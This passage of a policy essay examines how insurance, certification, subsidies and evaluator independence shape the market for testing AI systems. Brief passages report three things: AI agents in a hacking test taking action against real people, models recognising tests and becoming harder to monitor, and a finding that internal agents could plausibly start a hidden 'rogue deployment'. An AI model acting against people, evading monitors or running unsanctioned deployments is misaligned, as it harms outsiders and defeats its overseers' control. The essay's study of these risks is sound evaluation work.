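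AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That would be better protection than anything the rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Its chief executive has said that "leading insurers" offer the cover, so other companies presumably carry some of the risk. AIUC also helps clients fix their safeguards before testing them. Desai praises the joint offering but warns in the same article that an evaluator who helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny.

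SOC 2 shows where this might lead. Zeltser thinks auditors who compete for repeat business by promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) argues more harshly that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. RISCPoint competes for this work and has an interest in discrediting cheap rivals. But its complaint is what we would expect from Akerlof's argument about hidden quality, and it concerns a market that operates without public money.

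### What an insurer could add

An insurer loses money when a reassuring test turns out to be wrong, so it has a reason the vendor lacks to care about the test's quality. For example, a hotel chain's booking agent might cause $400,000 of claims a year if nobody tested it, and $250,000 if regular tests led the chain to fix the worst faults. An insurer could take $120,000 off the premium for a properly tested agent and still gain $30,000. If the tests cost $80,000, the chain would gain $40,000 by buying them. If a lenient test left claims at $400,000, the insurer would lose the whole $120,000 discount, so it would soon stop accepting that tester's certificates.

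Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives examples of insurers improving safety in this way. Fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers paid for crash ratings. Insurers that cover losses from hacking used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on certain protections. (Trout works at AIUC, though the research predates the job.)

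AI insurers have few past claims to base prices on. Trout considers this lack of data a distraction, because every new risk lacks data at first and red-teaming an AI system is cheap. ElevenLabs likewise says its thousands of tests give insurers the risk profile they need.

Tests supply only part of that profile. Suppose an agent fails 0.2% of simulated attacks and handles a million calls a year. If one call in 10,000 resembles an attack, the insurer should expect one failure every five years. If one in 100 does, it should expect 20 a year. The fair premium differs a hundredfold between the two cases, even though the test result is the same. Insurers can narrow the range as claims come in, provided the agents don't change too much. Trout accepts that rapid change is a problem, because past losses may no longer predict future ones.

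Insurers can also profit without paying attention to safety. Trout notes that insurance against hacking is profitable even with crude prices based on a customer's size and industry. These prices discourage companies from taking on too much risky activity, but they give nobody a reason to buy an audit. Insurance can also make customers less careful, since somebody else will pay. After an incident, some insurers have sent in lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, expect liability insurers to do little to make AI companies safer. Trout agrees that insurance won't work well here without supporting public policy, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability.

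### When every claim arrives at once

An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times. If it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a year, it can expect about ten claims and $50 million of losses, and will very rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and a single flaw would hit them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average loss is still $50 million, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive the bad year.

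The platforms that make certification cheap increase this danger, because thousands of agents share the same safeguards. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) identifies shared models as one of the main obstacles to insuring AI, since one failure could spread across whole industries.

Insurers refuse to cover such risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted cover for terrorism or stopped selling it, and the US government had to intervene. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for lawsuits over harms far smaller than the catastrophes experts fear.

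Trout's best evidence that insurers could handle catastrophes comes from nuclear power. With very little data, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. They also inspect plants and help accredit operators. But American nuclear insurance relies on a pool of insurers and on a mutual, which is a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Trout wants AI companies to form a mutual too, and wants the government to consider making insurance compulsory if they don't. A mutual with five members couldn't spread a large loss very far, but it would be useful because each developer would have a financial reason to have the others inspected.

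### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Most companies that deploy AI agents didn't build the underlying model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, the agency loses reputation or faces a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

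The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can add safety training with their own data before they compete for customers. Accidents add b/N^β to the cost of each sale, where N is the effective amount of training from both sources, b is the accident cost when N is 1, and β is how quickly that cost falls as N grows. With β = 1, doubling N halves the accident cost.

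Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because a safer agency takes business from its rivals. With five agencies, moderately similar services and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply about 50% more training than the level that maximises combined profits. But stronger competition can also reduce safety spending, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

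The provider may spend too little on fixing mistakes. Suppose ten agencies each spend $1 million teaching the chatbot to avoid the same mistake, and the provider could fix it for all of them for $6 million. The fix would save the agencies $10 million, but if the provider can capture only half of that in higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't make the fix. Together the agencies would pay the full $6 million, but each negotiates alone and only after the provider has spent the money. Vaccine manufacturers faced a similar problem before donors promised in advance to buy vaccines at a set price.

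Tsoy compares several things that a government could do about this:

| Measure | When it makes the agencies' chatbots safer | Effect on profits | Main public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum for each chatbot | If the minimum is above what the market would reach | Can rise at first, but a strict minimum may make agencies give up AI | Running the audits |
| Audits that enforce a minimum for the provider's model | Only if it exceeds the level the chatbots would reach anyway | Can rise at first, but a strict minimum may drive the provider out | Running the audits |
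| Higher fines for accidents | Whenever they make accidents costlier to the agencies | Fall | Little |
| Subsidy to the agencies | If they are doing some training themselves | Rise | The subsidy |
| Subsidy to the provider | If the agencies have stopped adding their own training | Rise | The subsidy |

In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 million would persuade the provider to do the training and save the industry $4 million overall. But the chatbots would be no safer, because the agencies would stop doing the same training themselves. Auditing the provider's model has the same limitation, since a moderate requirement saves duplicated work but only a demanding one improves the final product.

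These results assume that an audit measures safety accurately and that the government enforces it perfectly, so they can't show whether a market for audits would be rigorous. Tsoy considers only smaller, more predictable errors, not catastrophic risk. The main model's welfare comparison also doesn't directly count harm to consumers.

### What private buyers will pay for

Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can reinforce one another. A bank choosing an AI agent might ask for a certificate, an insurer might use the same test results to set a premium, and an investor might want to see both before buying shares in the vendor. Each use makes the test more valuable to the company that pays for it. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures because this works best if everyone reports results in the same form.

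Business customers value an AI project at its expected return minus λσ, where σ is how widely the return might vary and λ is how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. A project with an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $8 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth $6 million. If testing and insurance halved σ, the project would be worth $8 million, so the company could sensibly pay up to $2 million for them. During a boom, companies may ignore the uncertainty and skip the tests. Some AI suppliers have also offered customers unlimited compensation, which gives customers less reason to ask for evidence.

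Private buyers will therefore probably fund routine checks on deployed products, such as whether an agent leaks data, invents refund policies or obeys instructions hidden in an email. These failures cost the buyer money and are common enough for customers to notice and insurers to count. This market has some public support, since AIUC-1 draws on guidance from a federal standards agency and many of its customers are in regulated industries, but it doesn't seem to need subsidies for the tests themselves. Its main weakness is that the tests are too lenient, and selling more of them won't fix that.

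Customers and insurers give developers little reason to buy tests for severe harm to outsiders. The formula of Tomei and colleagues counts only the company's own returns unless somebody deliberately adds the harm to others, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, as Trout points out. A company that could pay at most $2 billion has no more financial reason to prevent $20 billion of damage than $2 billion. A developer might still buy such tests to protect its reputation or satisfy the government, as the autumn's agreements with evaluators show. AIUC-1's requirements also cover cyberattacks and threats to national security, but Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in that area, and a bank buying a customer-service agent has little reason to pay for more.

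## Which lessons from other markets carry over to AI evaluation

Private buyers have little reason to pay for tests of severe harm to outsiders. People who want public money for such tests often point to other markets that governments helped to start. The table compares these markets with the AI cases and adds one failure, Britain's Green Deal for home insulation.

| Case | What people bought | Could anyone measure its quality? | Buyers | Did cost fall with volume? | Who paid the assessor? | Could support end? |
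|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German solar power | Electricity from panels | Yes, with a meter | Tens of thousands of households early on | Yes, though research helped too | Nobody needed one | Yes, after more than a decade |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Doses | Yes, against a written specification | One alliance buying for 60 countries | Prices fell modestly | An independent committee judged the vaccines | The top-up could, but donors still pay much of the base price |
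| FedRAMP | Security assessments | Only by redoing much of the work | Hundreds of cloud suppliers | Nobody knows | The supplier | There was little subsidy, but the purchasing rule has to stay |
| Credit ratings | Opinions on bonds | Only years later | Thousands of borrowers | Unclear | The borrower | The big agencies kept their lead after regulators relied on them less |
| Gujarat's audits | Pollution readings | Yes, by measuring again | Hundreds of plants | No, the fee was fixed | The plant, then a common pool | Donors left, but the legal duty stayed |
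| Green Deal | Home energy assessments and loans | Partly, from later energy use | 14,000 households took loans | The government couldn't tell | Households, with some subsidies | No, lending stopped when public funding did |
| Licensed private regulators (proposed) | Oversight of AI developers | Easily for car crashes, barely for rare catastrophes | A handful of frontier developers | Untested | The developer | Not in the game-theoretic model |
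| British AI assurance | Tests, audits and standards | Partly | Many businesses, few frontier developers | Too early to tell | Usually the client, but the state tests frontier models free | Too early to tell |
| US frontier audits | Yearly audits | Partly | A handful of frontier developers | Too early to tell | The developer | There is almost no subsidy, but demand rests on pledges and state law |
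| AI agent certification | Tests and certificates | Partly, from later failures | A growing number of software companies | Perhaps, on shared platforms | The vendor | It has hardly needed any |

Solar power is the only case with a good answer in every column. Tests of frontier models have a bad or unknown answer in nearly all of them.

Being able to measure quality probably matters most, because it makes some of the other problems harmless. German households had a meter on the wall, so they didn't need to worry about an assessor's motives. Bond investors could check a rating only years later, so they depended heavily on whether the agency had a reason to be honest.

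### The Green Deal

Solar panels and vaccines are famous partly because they succeeded. If governments tried to start twenty markets and five lasted, readers who heard mainly about those five would conclude that such schemes usually work. The Green Deal's failure doesn't reveal the true success rate either, but the scheme resembles AI assurance more closely than the solar market does, because the government set up a system of accredited assessors and hoped that customers would come.

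From 2013, a British household could borrow money for insulation or a new boiler and repay it through its energy bills. An accredited assessor visited the home and recommended improvements, a provider offered a loan, and an accredited installer did the work. Under a "golden rule", the expected savings on bills had to cover the repayments.

The golden rule excluded most of the expensive work. According to the National Audit Office's *Green Deal and Energy Company Obligation* (2016), insulating the outside of a typical semi-detached house with solid walls cost £12,000 and saved £260 a year. Repaying the full cost over 25 years at 7% interest would take about £1,030 a year. The rule would allow a loan of only about £3,000, and the household would have to find the other £9,000.

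The energy minister told Parliament that the scheme could improve 26 million homes. The government forecast more than £1.1 billion of loans by the end of 2015, but households borrowed only £50 million. The government had spent £240 million on the scheme, or about £17,000 for each of the 14,000 households that took a loan. The responsible department thought other policies would probably have saved the same energy.

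Assessors got some work because a separate legal duty required large energy suppliers to improve homes, and much of that work usually started with an assessment. Suppliers accounted for 96% of the 1.4 million homes improved. The duty created the demand that accreditation and loans had not. The government had expected businesses to spend £422 million on taking part, including training and accreditation, but never found out how much they spent.

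Many people had warned the department that households would be hard to persuade. Its forecast relied on a survey of what people said they would buy, although its own consultants advised against using the survey in this way. It didn't test the final design on consumers, because it believed that a market-led scheme carried little financial risk for the government. It also set no target for the loans, so it had no benchmark for recognising that the scheme was failing. An AI assurance programme could easily repeat the forecasting mistake by relying on surveys in which businesses say they want trustworthy AI, when asking 50 of them to pay £20,000 for an audit would be a much better test of demand.

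People borrowed so little through the Green Deal that there wasn't much growth to preserve when the government halted it in July 2015. The National Audit Office accepts that its value for money might still have improved with more time, since most of the costs came at the start. The sudden stop may also have made the next scheme more expensive, because businesses that have seen one programme end abruptly want a higher return before they invest in training again.

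### Experience that goes out of date

What solar manufacturers learned stayed useful because panels changed little from year to year. Tests of AI models become outdated sooner. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had released a larger set of tasks in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

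In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR was already describing the tests as nearly saturated by early March, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in them. The best estimate of the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle was about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A customer couldn't tell from this whether the model could handle most of a day's work or more than a week's.

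In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

Longer tasks also cost more to prepare. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that measuring how long people take becomes hard as tasks lengthen. If an evaluator pays three specialists $150 an hour to try each task, a one-hour task costs $450 and a forty-hour task costs $18,000. Cotra notes that the length of task models could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at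 about 3.6 months. An evaluator that lengthened its tasks at the faster pace would, after a year, pay about ten times as much for the same number of tasks.

Safety precautions add to the cost of evaluation. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by the start of October. A pause like that might put a small private evaluator out of business.

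Models are also becoming harder to examine. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models also more often identify their situation as a possible test, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

If nobody updates the tests, they will increasingly understate the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator that reports the highest level of danger its tests detect. If the true level is y, the chance that the evaluator reports s or less is exp(−∫ₛʸ r(u)du), where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u.

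For example, if the sensitivity is 1 at every level up to 10, and zero above that because no tests exist, the report for a model at level 10 will be about one level too low on average. If the next model reaches level 14, the report will be about five levels too low. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting money between tests close to current models' abilities and tests for much more severe dangers, which would limit how long a serious danger could go unnoticed. They also warn that competition between developers can prevent testing resources from building up, or stop people from acting on good results.

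Tests go out of date, which weakens the argument that a temporary subsidy can start a market that then grows by itself. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 good tests a year. If they all stayed useful, it would have 100 after five years, and a newcomer would struggle to catch up. If half of its stock became useless each year, it would never have more than 40, and a newcomer working at the same rate would have 35 after three years, so the evaluator's early lead would soon be small.

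A government that backs a poor testing method early may not be stuck with it for long. Its investment in secure test environments, access agreements and staff who know how to investigate strange results will probably remain useful for longer than any particular set of test questions.

### Whether AI will make evaluation cheaper

Costs might fall anyway, because AI can do much of the work. Software agents can run tests overnight and read thousands of transcripts, the records of what a model did. In February, METR already mentioned automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. If an evaluation costs $200,000 to design and $300,000 to run and interpret, and agents cut the running and interpreting cost by 90%, the total falls from $500,000 to $230,000, of which $200,000 is design.

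METR has also asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. At that rate, models may well design useful evaluations soon.

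Using AI models to design tests would make tests more plentiful, which could offset much of the cost of replacing old ones. It would do less to build trust in the results. If a developer's own model designs the test for its successor, somebody has to check that the test isn't too easy, and customers will find the test at least as hard to judge as a human evaluator's work.

### When developers aim for the score

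Publishing an AI test gives developers something to aim for, whereas reading an electricity meter doesn't change how solar panels work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences in a simulation built at Stanford, with six developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media and four kinds of funder. Each AI model in it has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent.

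Every test gives the six abilities different weights. Developers don't know the exact weights but learn about them from their scores. Over 40 monthly rounds, they divide their budgets between research, safety and the product. Scores influence which model customers choose, but customers' satisfaction depends on the model's real abilities and their own needs. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders.

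The researchers compared a market where all 13 tests were public with one where all were private. For each test, they measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the test matched best. When language models made the decisions, keeping the tests private narrowed the gap on ten but widened it on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Under the simple rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

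The gap widened because the simulation's private tests weighted abilities slightly differently from the public versions. For example, a model that scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning would get 60.5 on a public medical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. It would get 65 on a private version that weighted them equally, though it would be no more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation were stronger at reasoning because the tests as a whole rewarded it more. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

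Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to investigate. They chose the tests' weights and the customers' needs themselves, and didn't examine whether real private tests shift the weights like this. When they counted only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. Their market also has no new developers and leaves out the internal tests that real companies use to decide whether to release a model.

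There are signs of a similar gap in practice. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, although people disagree about what the result means.

The simulation is a warning about the limits of secrecy. Keeping questions hidden, as AVERI did at Google, stops a developer from training a model on them, but it doesn't show that they measure what the public needs. A government that pays for thousands of tests influences what developers try to improve, so a badly chosen test could do more harm if the subsidy succeeds than if it fails.

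### Customers who also control access

A solar manufacturer could survive losing any one German household as a customer, but frontier evaluators depend on a handful of companies, and for more than income. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided access and tokens for using their models. Public money could replace the tokens for a model that is on sale, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want to share.

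This dependence hasn't kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

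But a developer can still control how much of the evidence outsiders see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement. They would have had to do so even if a public fund had paid for the whole assessment.

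Tipping also works differently when there are few developers. In Arthur's model, momentum comes from many separate purchases, but in a market with five developers, one developer's decision changes adoption by 20 percentage points. Six companies signed the White House accord on the same day, and they could lose interest in outside audits just as quickly. A subsidy can't build much momentum among so few customers, but a legal duty could stop them from leaving the market.

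The market for testing ordinary business products is more like the solar and cloud security markets, because it has many customers and a tester can often try the product without special access. An evaluator there can afford to lose a client over a harsh report, which makes honest work easier but doesn't guarantee it. The rating agencies had thousands of clients and still became lenient.
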